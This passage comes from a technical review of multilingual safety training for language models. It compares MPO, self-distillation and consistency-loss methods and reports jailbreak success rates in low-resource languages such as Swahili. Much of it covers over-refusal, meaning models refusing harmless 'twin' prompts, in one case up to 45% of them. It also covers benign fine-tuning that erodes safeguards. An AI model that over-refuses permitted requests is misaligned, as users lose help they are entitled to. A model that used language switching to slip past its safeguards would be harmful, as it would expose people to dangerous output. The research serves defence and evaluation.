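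### The reward gap

*MPO* measures how strongly a model favours a safe answer $y_w$ over an unsafe one $y_l$ with the length-normalized reward gap:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is an average log-probability per token. In English, Llama 3.1 8B had a mean gap of 1.58. Since $e^{1.58} \approx 4.9$, a typical token of the safe answer was almost five times as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the safe answer's typical token was only 1.05 times as likely.

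The table compares the gaps with attack success rates on the same 100 prompts. The rates count invalid answers as failures.

| Language | Llama 3.1: gap | Rate | Gemma 2: gap | Rate | Qwen2.5: gap | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
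| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

For Gemma 2, the larger a language's gap, the lower its attack success rate, across all six languages. The other two models show the same pattern except for swaps between languages next to each other in the ranking. Gap sizes are less comparable across models, since a gap of about 0.7 went with a 9% failure rate in one model and 21% in another. In Qwen2.5, Swahili had a larger gap than Bengali but a much higher failure rate. The gap compares two given answers, so it can't show whether a model would write gibberish instead of either.

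Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually short. Suppose a refusal has 10 tokens, the burglary directions have 100, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.5. The summed log-probabilities are −6.9 and −69.3, which looks like a strong preference for refusing, even though the average per token is the same for both answers. When *MPO* measured the gap as DPO does, with sums and a comparison to the base model, Llama 3.1 scored 27.0 in English, 29.8 in Swahili and 32.2 in Bengali, so its least safe languages looked safest.

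### Training Swahili to match the English gap

MPO takes each translated pair and trains the model until the gap in the target language, $\text{RG}^t$, matches the gap for the same pair in English, $\text{RG}^d$:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d)^2\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h^d - h^d_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\big]$$

A frozen copy of the original model supplies $\text{RG}^d$, so the target stays fixed during training. The second term protects English by penalizing any difference between the model's internal representation of the English prompt at the last token, $h^d$, and the frozen copy's. The total loss is the sum of the two terms.

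The gradient of the first term is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_1 = 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d)\,\nabla_\theta \text{RG}^t\big]$$

With Llama 3.1's two average gaps and $\beta = 1$, the value the paper used for that model, the bracket is $0.05 - 1.58 = -1.53$. The loss is 2.34 and the multiplier is $2 \times (-1.53) = -3.06$. Training moves against the gradient, so it widens the Swahili gap with a weight of 3.06. Each of the refusal's 10 tokens gets an upward push of 0.306, and each of the 100 tokens of directions a downward push of 0.031. If training could adjust the gap directly, one step of size 0.1 would raise it from 0.05 to 0.36 and reduce the loss from 2.34 to 1.50. An Arabic pair with a gap of 0.60 would get a weight of only 1.96.

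The loss stops changing the Swahili gap when it matches the English gap, and narrows it when it is larger. The paper's appendix wrongly says that the loss pushes to preserve or enlarge a larger Swahili gap. This is wrong because a squared loss pulls towards its target from both sides. DPO has no such target and keeps widening the gap.

The probability of replying in Swahili at all cancels out of the DPO loss. MPO normalizes by length, so the logarithm of that probability remains in its loss, with weight $1/10 - 1/100 = 0.09$ in this example. Training therefore slightly favours Swahili replies while the gap is too small.

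Using the 700 translated pairs described in the previous section, MPO cut Llama 3.1's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.91% to 5.98%, compared with 14.65% for DPO. In Swahili, the rate was 10.79% with MPO and 37.14% with DPO. ORPO, the best of the eight other preference methods compared, averaged 11.48%. MPO also lowered Gemma 2's average from 10.95% to 6.77%. Qwen2.5's average fell least in relative terms, from 37.62% to 30.32%, and the model still failed on 92.38% of Swahili prompts. The paper attributes this to Qwen2.5's weak Bengali and Swahili, in which it often wrote text unrelated to the question.

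### How much of the signal comes from English?

*MPO* also trained Llama 3.1 with other targets in place of the English gap. The last column shows results on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model follows ordinary multi-turn instructions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Target for the gap | MultiJail average | MultiJail Swahili | MT-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.91% | 37.78% | 5.17 |
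| English gap of each pair (MPO) | 5.98% | 10.79% | 5.25 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 56.91% | 85.08% | 4.82 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 21.17% | 45.08% | 5.09 |
| Fixed at 1.58 | 5.13% | 13.97% | 5.17 |
| Fixed at 2.0 | 2.12% | 6.03% | 4.47 |
| Arabic gap of each pair | 16.99% | 46.35% | – |
| Swahili gap of each pair | 44.50% | 81.90% | – |

The results hardly support the paper's claim that pair-by-pair English gaps are better than a fixed target of 1.58. The fixed target did slightly better on average safety and slightly worse in Swahili and on MT-Bench. The size of the target mattered more than whether it varied between pairs. The Arabic gaps, which average about 0.6, gave roughly the same result as a fixed target of 0.5, and targets near zero made the model less safe than it had been. The English gaps therefore seem to provide little more than a sensible target size, which a developer could also find by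 trying a few values.

Removing the term that protects English representations lowered the attack success rate slightly, to 4.87%, but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.25 to 4.86. Replacing the term with a KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF, raised the attack success rate to 42.06%, which is worse than with no training. The paper's explanation is that the penalty constrained the model too tightly, but this doesn't account for the loss of safety, because a tight constraint should only have kept the model from improving.

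Without length normalization, the rate was 45.13%, also worse than before training. This may be because the loss pulls the Swahili gap towards the English gap from either direction. Swahili text usually takes more tokens than English, so summed log-probabilities can make the Swahili gap look larger than the English one, and the loss would then train the model towards the harmful answer. Computing the English gap from the model being trained instead of the frozen copy gave the worst rate, 64.66%, because the two gaps can then match by shrinking together.

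### The model as its own teacher

MSD, the method that Qin and colleagues propose, needs only the prompts, whereas MPO still needs translated answers. MSD runs two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. If the question is in Swahili, for example, the student receives only that question, while the teacher also receives the English original and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Swahili. Having the question in English makes the teacher much more likely to refuse, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

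One of the two writes an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens. Both then give their probabilities for each next token, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \tilde{w}_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x^{\text{sw}}, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x^{\text{sw}}, x^{\text{en}}, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $p_S$ is the student, $p_T$ the teacher, $x^{\text{sw}}$ and $x^{\text{en}}$ the two versions of the question, and $C$ the instruction. In the on-policy version the student writes the answer, so it gets corrections on its own mistakes. In the off-policy version the teacher writes it. The teacher's parameters stay frozen.

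A few tokens decide whether an answer is a refusal, so each token gets a weight before the weights are rescaled to average 1:

$$w_t = \Big(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log K}\Big)\big(1 - p_S(y^*_t)\big)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's $K = 32$ most likely tokens, which is low when the teacher is confident, and $y^*_t$ is the teacher's most likely token. Suppose the teacher gives *Siwezi* 95% and *Kwanza* 5% at the first token, while the student gives *Siwezi* only 10%. The entropy is 0.20 and $\log 32$ is 3.47, so the weight is $0.94 \times 0.90 \approx 0.85$. At a later token, if the teacher is equally confident but the student already gives the teacher's most likely token 90%, the weight is 0.09, about a ninth of the first token's.

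The real differences in weight were smaller. GPT-4o marked which parts of 1,000 answers expressed the safety decision, and those tokens had weights about 1.6 to 1.7 times as high as the rest. On-policy training lowered Llama 3 8B's average MultiJail rate from 21.21% to 3.33% without the weights and 2.03% with them, so most of the gain came from the teacher rather than the weights.

The training prompts, like those for the SFT and DPO baselines, came from XSafety in four languages. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail for the six languages that Qin and colleagues left out: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. The averages are calculated from the figures for each language.

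| Model | Six untrained languages, before | Off-policy | On-policy | Swahili, before | Swahili, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.9% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 69.5% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 32.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.4% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 99.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 27.0% | 15.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 67.6% |

These improvements are large, even though nobody supplied prompts in these languages. Qwen-3-8B is still the exception, and most of its remaining Swahili failures are invalid text.

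The teacher needs both the English question and the instruction. With only the question, Llama 3's average rate across all ten languages was 6.98%, and with only the instruction it was 8.00%. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal instead gave a rate of 11.55% and cut the model's score on the MMMLU knowledge test from 48% to 19%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the student then learns a shortcut to that refusal. Letting the teacher slowly follow the student also worked badly. At the fastest update rate they tried, Qwen-3-8B ended at 35.49%, well above its untrained 21.68%. MPO's frozen English gap and MSD's frozen teacher both suggest that a developer should take the English signal from the original model and keep it fixed.

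The paper lists the cost of MSD's response data as $0, but someone still has to translate the prompts. MSD also took longer per pass through the data with Llama 3, at 2.10 GPU-hours compared with 1.35 for DPO. However, when each method had 30 minutes on one GPU, MSD reached 2.69% and DPO 11.09%.

### Making translated prompts look alike to the model

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary English preference training with a second loss that makes the model represent translations of a prompt in the same way. If the Swahili burglary question produces nearly the same internal state as the English one, what the model learned about refusing in English should also apply in Swahili.

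For each prompt, the method takes the model's internal state at the last prompt token in each of $m$ languages, passes it through a learned linear map and scales the result to length 1. The $m$ vectors become the columns of a matrix $Z$. The singular values of $Z$, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the vectors lie along one line, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The consistency loss for one prompt rewards that:

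$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates the singular values, and $\lambda$ weights the consistency term. For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. At $c = 0.2$ they are 1.10 and 0.89, and the loss with $\tau = 1$ is 0.60. At $c = 0.9$ they are 1.38 and 0.32, and the loss with the same $\tau$ is 0.30.

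Bu and colleagues used 2,835 English pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and translated only the prompts into nine languages. The table gives the share of safe answers on 180 held-out prompts per language.

| Model and training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 93.3% | 53.3% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| English DPO | 99.4% | 70.6% | 7.2% | 30.0% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
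| English DPO with consistency loss | 99.4% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 95.6% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 41.1% | 18.9% | 81.8% |
| English DPO | 95.0% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 48.7% | 16.6% | 81.5% |
| English DPO with consistency loss | 98.3% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.8% |

Training on English pairs alone hardly helped in Kurdish, or in Swahili for Qwen2.5. Adding the consistency loss closed most of the gap. It also helped in five MultiJail languages not used in training, where Qwen2.5's average attack success rate fell from 8.06% to 0.51%, compared with 3.62% for English DPO alone. The loss also worked with SFT and other preference methods, but the gains were smaller when the English training was weak, as one would expect, because the loss contains no information about harm.

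The Swahili result for Qwen2.5 is suspect because the model can barely write Swahili, and a loss on Swahili prompts does not teach it to. One explanation is that the model now refuses in English. Every answer in its training data was in English, and the consistency loss acted by default on the final layer, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. A safety judge has no reason to mark down an English refusal. Users of this method should check which languages the model replies in before trusting the gain.

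On MultiJail, Bu and colleagues report a 30.79% attack success rate for the untrained Qwen2.5 in Swahili, while the other two papers report 98% and 99% for the same model and prompts. Bu and colleagues probably did not count invalid answers as failures, so their very low rates after training can't show that the answers made sense.

### What happened when other teams reran MPO

Qin and colleagues and Bu and colleagues both used MPO as a baseline, and neither reproduced its clear lead. On Llama 3 8B, Qin and colleagues measured an average rate of 11.84% for MPO on MultiJail, where lower is safer, compared with 8.48% for plain SFT and 8.44% for DPO. The whole difference came from the four training languages, where MPO averaged 11.5% and the other two 3% to 4%. In Bengali, MPO raised the model's rate from 13.97% to 22.22%. All three methods averaged about 12% across the six untrained languages,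 but in Swahili MPO lowered the rate to 14.92%, while SFT and DPO left it above 50%.

Other results from the same rerun favour MPO. On the translated PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Llama 3 failed 4.38% of the time after MPO, against 5.24% after SFT and 8.62% after DPO, and the ranking was the same with two other judge models. On Qwen-3-8B, MPO beat every other baseline on MultiJail, with 12.44%.

When Bu and colleagues reran MPO, it raised Qwen2.5's share of safe answers only from 59.6% to 65.5%. The share rose greatly in Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish but fell from 93.3% to 81.1% in English. Gemma 2's average fell by almost 3 points.

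Both teams were promoting a rival method, and researchers tend to take less care with baselines. The source of the training answers may also matter. In the original experiments, the model wrote the chosen English refusals itself, so the English gap measured how strongly it preferred its own way of refusing. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o write both answers, and Bu and colleagues took both from the dataset. A model gives lower probability to another model's phrasing, which could shrink the English gap, and the fixed-target runs show that MPO does badly with a small target. This explanation is a guess because neither paper reports the English gaps, but a developer can check it in minutes by computing the average English gap on the training pairs. No other team seems to have rerun MSD or the consistency loss yet, and their much better results may also shrink when one does.

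### Do languages share a safeguard inside the model?

Training on English behaviour should work best if the model already handles harm in a similar way in every language. Researchers test whether it does by comparing the direction that abliteration removes, often called the refusal direction, across languages. For each language, they compute this direction as the difference between the model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts.

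Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, did this in 14 languages, mostly widely used ones, and found the refusal directions approximately parallel in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups outside English, as measured by the silhouette score, which rises towards 1 as items lie closer to their own group than to the other. Llama 3.1's score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They think the model has a common direction for refusing but often doesn't separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly enough in other languages.

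That account does not explain which languages fail. Llama 3.1 separated the two groups better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, from August 2026, reaches a much gloomier conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It asks how much of the English direction $r^{\text{en}}$ reappears in the direction $r^{\ell}$ for another language:

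$$\text{retained} = \frac{r^{\text{en}} \cdot r^{\ell}}{r^{\text{en}} \cdot r^{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language shift the model as far along the English direction as harmful prompts in English do. For literal translations, the value was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The value for Swahili was −7% in Mistral and −1% in Qwen2.5.

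The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Apart from Yoruba, the earlier study covered languages with far more training text than those in the African-language study. Before computing the directions, Wang and colleagues also removed the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse in each language, so their result describes prompts whose harm the model had largely recognized. When the model recognizes harm in Thai or Korean, it seems to represent that harm much as it does in English. The African-language study kept both kinds of prompts, and the model's failures in those languages may come mostly from not recognizing harm.

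This fits some of the training results. MPO sharply reduced Swahili failures in Llama 3.1, where English and Swahili share part of the signal, but hardly reduced them in Qwen2.5, where the two languages share none. However, Qwen2.5 also writes poor Swahili, which would produce the same pattern.

MSD's success in Swahili is harder to interpret, because that training included no Swahili prompts. Llama 3's partial link between Swahili and English may have been enough to transfer the new behaviour, or the model may have become more likely to refuse any prompt it can only partly parse. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the model on harmless Swahili prompts.

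### English blind spots

All three methods depend on good safeguards in English. Qin and colleagues warn that a student may inherit or even amplify its teacher's failures. This risk is modest for most common harms. Teachers given the English prompt and the instruction failed on 0.3% to 5.8% of MultiJail answers, depending on the model, far less often than the untrained models.

Harms that English training never covered are a bigger worry. One example is the Filipino question about whether Badjao children should go to school. If the model treats the English translation as harmless, the MSD teacher will answer it and the student will learn to do the same. MPO could do more damage. If the model favoured the safe answer by a gap of 0.6 in Filipino but only 0.1 in English, the squared loss would train the Filipino gap down to the English level. The consistency loss would pull the Filipino question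 towards an English one that the model treats as harmless.

*MPO* defends the approach by arguing that safety guidelines are universal principles. That is reasonable for burglary and bomb-making, but much less reasonable for insults and exclusions that depend on local history. None of the three papers could have detected this problem, because their safety tests rely on harmful prompts originally written in English. A developer can look for it by translating native speakers' harmful prompts into English and checking whether the original model refuses them. If it doesn't refuse a prompt, the safe answer has to come from people who know the local context.

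## Checking for refusals of harmless requests and loss of ability

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse burglary questions in Swahili, and a user who has lost a key asks in Swahili how to get into their own house. The model can fail this user by refusing, by giving bad advice because the training damaged its abilities, or by giving good advice in English or broken Swahili.

Each kind of failure needs its own test. In the RefusEU experiments, multiple-choice scores hardly changed after English-only training, yet the smaller model answered about half of the prompts in low-resource languages in the wrong language. A win rate on ordinary requests, such as the 71% achieved by the best safety-trained Aya model, is little evidence of how a model handles requests that only look harmful.

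### Harmful prompts and their harmless twins

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag built the largest resource for this problem, MSafeTemp, which they describe in *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026). Safety-trained models often refuse to translate a harmful prompt, so the team took the harm out first:

1. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, replaced the words that made an English prompt harmful with labelled slots. The burglary question would become "How can I get into [place] to [purpose]?"
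2. The same model translated this harmless template and left the slots in place.
3. It then filled the slots in the target language with general harmful terms, with local harmful terms, or with harmless ones.
4. A model from another family, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the results.

Filled with harmless terms, the Swahili template could produce *Nawezaje kuingia nyumbani kwangu ili nichukue koti?* ("How can I get into my own house to fetch a coat?") as a counterpart to the burglary question.

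The local terms come from a list of groups, events and institutions for each language. They didn't make most models fail more often, but they exposed different failures. Olmo-3-7B refused five German requests for a message urging people to harass someone, including one about football fans and a referee. But it complied when the request named a far-right movement and used that movement's insult for naturalized citizens.

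The team expanded 2,500 English prompts from the WildGuardMix collection into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, and set aside all prompts derived from 500 of the originals for testing. A second test uses 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, expanded into 60 languages.

The twins are the weakest part of the data. Safety professionals who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages endorsed 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the benign ones. They called 19% of the benign labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the rest. They endorsed nearly all labels of both kinds in English and German, so in the other nine languages they endorsed only about 53% of the benign ones. Ten of the 11 languages are European and the other is Chinese, so nobody has checked the Swahili twins this way. Some of the refusals counted below as over-refusals are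 probably justified.

### Current open models

The table shows results for some leading open models. An attack succeeds only if the answer contains harmful content, so gibberish does not count. The first three columns of figures use HarmBench prompts, and the last uses the held-out WildGuardMix prompts.

| Model | Attack success, English originals | Attack success, translated | Twins refused, HarmBench | Twins refused, WildGuardMix |
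|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Someone who tested Olmo only in English would have called it perfectly safe. Llama shows the opposite pattern and fails most often in English. GPT-OSS-20B is safe in every language at the price of refusing a third to almost half of the twins. Wrong labels can't explain all of that. Even if the 19% of twins that raters disputed were all harmful and the model refused every one, it would still have refused 16% to 32% of the others. (The judge belongs to the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, so this comparison needs some caution.)

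Qwen3.5-27B looks best overall, but it refused 31.1% of harmless requests when the team put them inside jailbreak wrappers, such as role-play instructions. Whether that is a fault depends on the product, since few ordinary users write this way.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) counted refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones, where they also refused 9.8% of harmless prompts. If a model already refuses harmless prompts at a similar rate before new training, the training did not cause all of the refusals measured afterward.

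### Training with benign answers and benign pairs

*How I Aligned Your Model* also used MSafeTemp to train chat models, first with SFT and then with DPO. The training signal in the SFT data was 10.5% refusals, 16% answers to harmless prompts from the safety data, and 73.5% general instructions.

For DPO, the SFT-trained model wrote its own answers, and a judge labelled them. In pairs for harmful prompts, the chosen answer was a refusal, as usual. In pairs for harmless prompts, a helpful answer was chosen and a refusal rejected. If the model hadn't refused a harmless prompt on its own, the team used a refusal that the model had been instructed to write. For Apertus-8B, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs (91%) came from harmless prompts, mainly because the model almost never gave harmful answers after SFT.

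The safety figures below are for HarmBench. MMLU tests knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics, both in English.

| Model and stage | Attack success | Twins refused, English | Twins refused, other languages | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| after SFT | 1.7% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 63.6% | 68.5% |
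| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 67.1% | 83.0% |
| after SFT | 4.3% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 60.6% | 75.6% |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 10.1% | 19.8% | 62.3% | 76.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.3% | 61.6% | 63.3% |
| after SFT | 3.0% | 10.2% | 13.4% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| after SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 61.7% | 51.4% |

For Llama, SFT removed most of the harmful answers but tripled over-refusal outside English. DPO then returned over-refusal almost to its original level and hardly changed attack success, but it did not restore the lost mathematical ability.

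Over-refusal rose for all three models in the languages other than English. In English, it stayed the same for Llama and Olmo and halved for Apertus, so testing only in English would have missed the increase.

DPO worked less well for Olmo, undoing only a third of the increase. Apertus-8B ended up refusing fewer twins than before any training. A newer version, Apertus-v1.5-8B, started at 23.2% outside English, and SFT lowered the rate to 13.5%. Three of the four models therefore had a rate of about 14% after SFT, whatever their starting point. The data mix seems to determine how cautious a model is after SFT, so a model that already refuses too much may benefit from SFT that would harm another.

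A judge model from a different family agreed closely with the main judge on over-refusals (a kappa of 0.90 on a sample). It classified most of the new refusals after SFT as partial or hedged, so the user with the lost key would more often have got a vague answer with a warning than an outright refusal.

Results on other test sets are less reassuring. On OR-Bench, a set of English prompts that look toxic but are supposed to be harmless, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 35.7% after SFT and fell only to 24.8% after DPO. DPO raised the rate from 26.4% to 49.8% for Olmo and from 27.4% to 34.6% for Apertus-8B. The judge model classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, which explains some of the refusals but not the increases. The twins in the test came from the same generator and kind of template as those in training, so DPO may have partly taught the models to recognise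 that kind of prompt.

Absolute refusal rates are hardly comparable between prompt sets. Before this training, Apertus-8B refused 8.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, another English set, and 82.6% of those in OR-Bench.

### Languages outside the training data

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not in the training data. Attack success on translated prompts fell there almost as much as in the trained languages:

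| Model | Trained languages, before | After SFT and DPO | Untrained languages, before | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

This is good evidence of transfer, but some results differ sharply from the averages. In Zulu, which was not in the training data, Apertus-8B improved only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Olmo got much worse in Amharic, from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was in the training data. Perhaps before training, Olmo wrote Amharic too badly to give harmful answers, and training improved its Amharic more than its refusals. All three models did well in Swahili, which was also in the training data, with final rates between 1.0% and 2.6%.

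### Why safety training causes over-refusal

A model that learns to refuse from perfectly labelled data can still refuse harmless questions. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies do little to explain why. Two other papers offer an explanation based on similarity.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful words from harmful training prompts and kept the remaining wording, which it calls refusal triggers. In "How can I get into my neighbour's house to steal?", the trigger would be something like "How can I get into a house?" In the models' internal representations, the harmless questions they rejected were closer to these triggers than the harmless questions they accepted. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a small Qwen2.5 model through SFT. Over-refusal appeared early, the model treated toxic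 and merely toxic-looking prompts as very similar, and SFT did not reduce this similarity.

A simplified model shows how the refusals spread. Let $h(x)$ be the representation of prompt $x$, scaled to length 1, and let the model refuse with probability $\sigma(z)$, where $z(x) = w \cdot h(x)$ and training adjusts only $w$. One step of size $\eta$ towards refusing the burglary question $x$ changes the score of the lost-key question $x'$ by

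$$\Delta z(x') = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(z(x))\big)\; h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

If the similarity $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ is 0.9, each update that moves the burglary question 1 unit towards refusal also moves the lost-key question 0.9 units towards refusal. Data that contain only refusals never move the lost-key question back, so training for longer or adding more refusals can't solve the problem.

Adding an equally strong push towards answering the lost-key question changes the burglary question's score by $1 - 0.9 = +0.1$ and the lost-key question's by $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. The two scores now move in opposite directions, but at only a tenth of the original speed. Benign twins can therefore teach the model the difference, but it may take many of them.

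The SFT data in MSafeTemp already contained more benign answers than refusals, but over-refusal outside English still rose in three of the four models. One likely reason is that SFT never directly lowers the probability of a hedged answer, whereas training on a preference pair with a refusal as the rejected answer does. Using the model's own answers in these pairs should also help, because the rejected refusals then include mistakes it actually makes.

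These explanations are plausible but untested. *How I Aligned Your Model* has no DPO run without benign pairs and none with answers written by another model, so it can't separate the two effects. Benign pairs also apparently work less well after some kinds of SFT. In two Apertus models whose SFT had used only the safety data, over-refusal outside English barely changed after DPO in one (12.5% to 12.2%) and rose in the other (10.9% to 13.2%).

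None of this explains why the increase was confined to languages other than English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that models could usually distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, but that harmfulness scores as a whole shifted between groups of languages. This shift may help explain the increase. If a model refuses prompts that score above a single threshold, training that lowers the threshold enough to catch harmful Swahili prompts may also catch harmless ones. This is my interpretation, and nobody has tested it on these models.

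Sampling training answers from the model itself also leaves out the harmless prompts it almost always refuses. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled four answers from an 8-billion-parameter model for each harmless but jailbreak-like prompt, and kept the prompt if at least one answer was not a refusal. The model refused 17.5% of the time on average. If refusals were independent, it would have refused all four times on only 0.1% of prompts, but it did so on 9%, so it refuses some prompts nearly every time. The DPO pairs described above also leave out such prompts, because each pair requires a helpful answer from the model itself. A person or another model has to write the answers to these prompts.

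### Knowledge and reasoning

Loss of ability is clearest in the comparison runs of Qin and colleagues, who trained four chat models on answers to XSafety prompts. The table gives average scores over 15 languages for MMMLU and 11 for MGSM.

| Model | MMMLU, untrained | SFT | DPO | MGSM, untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.17% | 17.65% | 41.53% | 56.04% | 20.84% | 53.13% |
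| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.26% | 50.55% | 58.04% | 63.89% | 52.95% | 62.91% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.05% | 24.00% | 31.86% | 10.95% | 6.22% | 11.04% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 64.65% | 59.22% | 65.15% | 64.87% | 73.42% | 65.35% |

SFT and DPO made Llama 3 about equally safe on MultiJail, but SFT ruined the model for other purposes. A developer who looked only at safety would have seen no reason to prefer either method.

The training probably hadn't erased the model's knowledge, however. After SFT, Llama 3 scored 5.1% in German and 5.0% in French, far below what random guessing would score, so it must usually have failed to give a valid option. A robust variant of DPO shows the same pattern in milder form, scoring 22.86% on MMMLU but still reaching 51.89% on MGSM. Reading a few dozen raw outputs would show whether the model refuses, rambles or picks wrong answers.

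SFT raised Qwen-3-8B's mathematics score by 8.6 points, which seems to be a counterexample. The largest gain was in English, from 51.6% to 92.8%, probably because SFT changed how the model presented its answers. The untrained model could evidently do the English problems already, since it scored 84.4% in Spanish, and Zhang and colleagues measured it at 92.1% on English school mathematics. Scores also rose by 13 to 21 points in Chinese, Japanese and Telugu. In Swahili, the mathematics score fell from 31.2% to 23.2% and the MMMLU score from 42.7% to 28.8%.

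SFT doesn't always reduce ability as much as it did for Llama 3. That model lost 34 points on MMMLU in English, while Llama 3.1 lost 7 points on MMLU with the MSafeTemp mix. The models and settings differ, but so does the training data. The MSafeTemp mix was mostly general instructions, while Llama 3's XSafety training included none.

The general data need to be good, though. When the MSafeTemp team started from the base version of Apertus-v1.5-8B, including general instructions raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 67.3% to 73.2%. But it lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, from 66.8% to 58.0%. This drop is consistent with the team's suspicion that its general instructions were of poor quality.

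Repairing lost ability with more fine-tuning can undo the safety training. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained small chat models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training on the Portuguese examples, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, while the version trained on English barely changed when tested in English. Other models became more likely to refuse. Changes in scores on a short knowledge test did not predict these shifts, so developers have to rerun the harmful prompts after every repair.

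### Answers in poor Swahili

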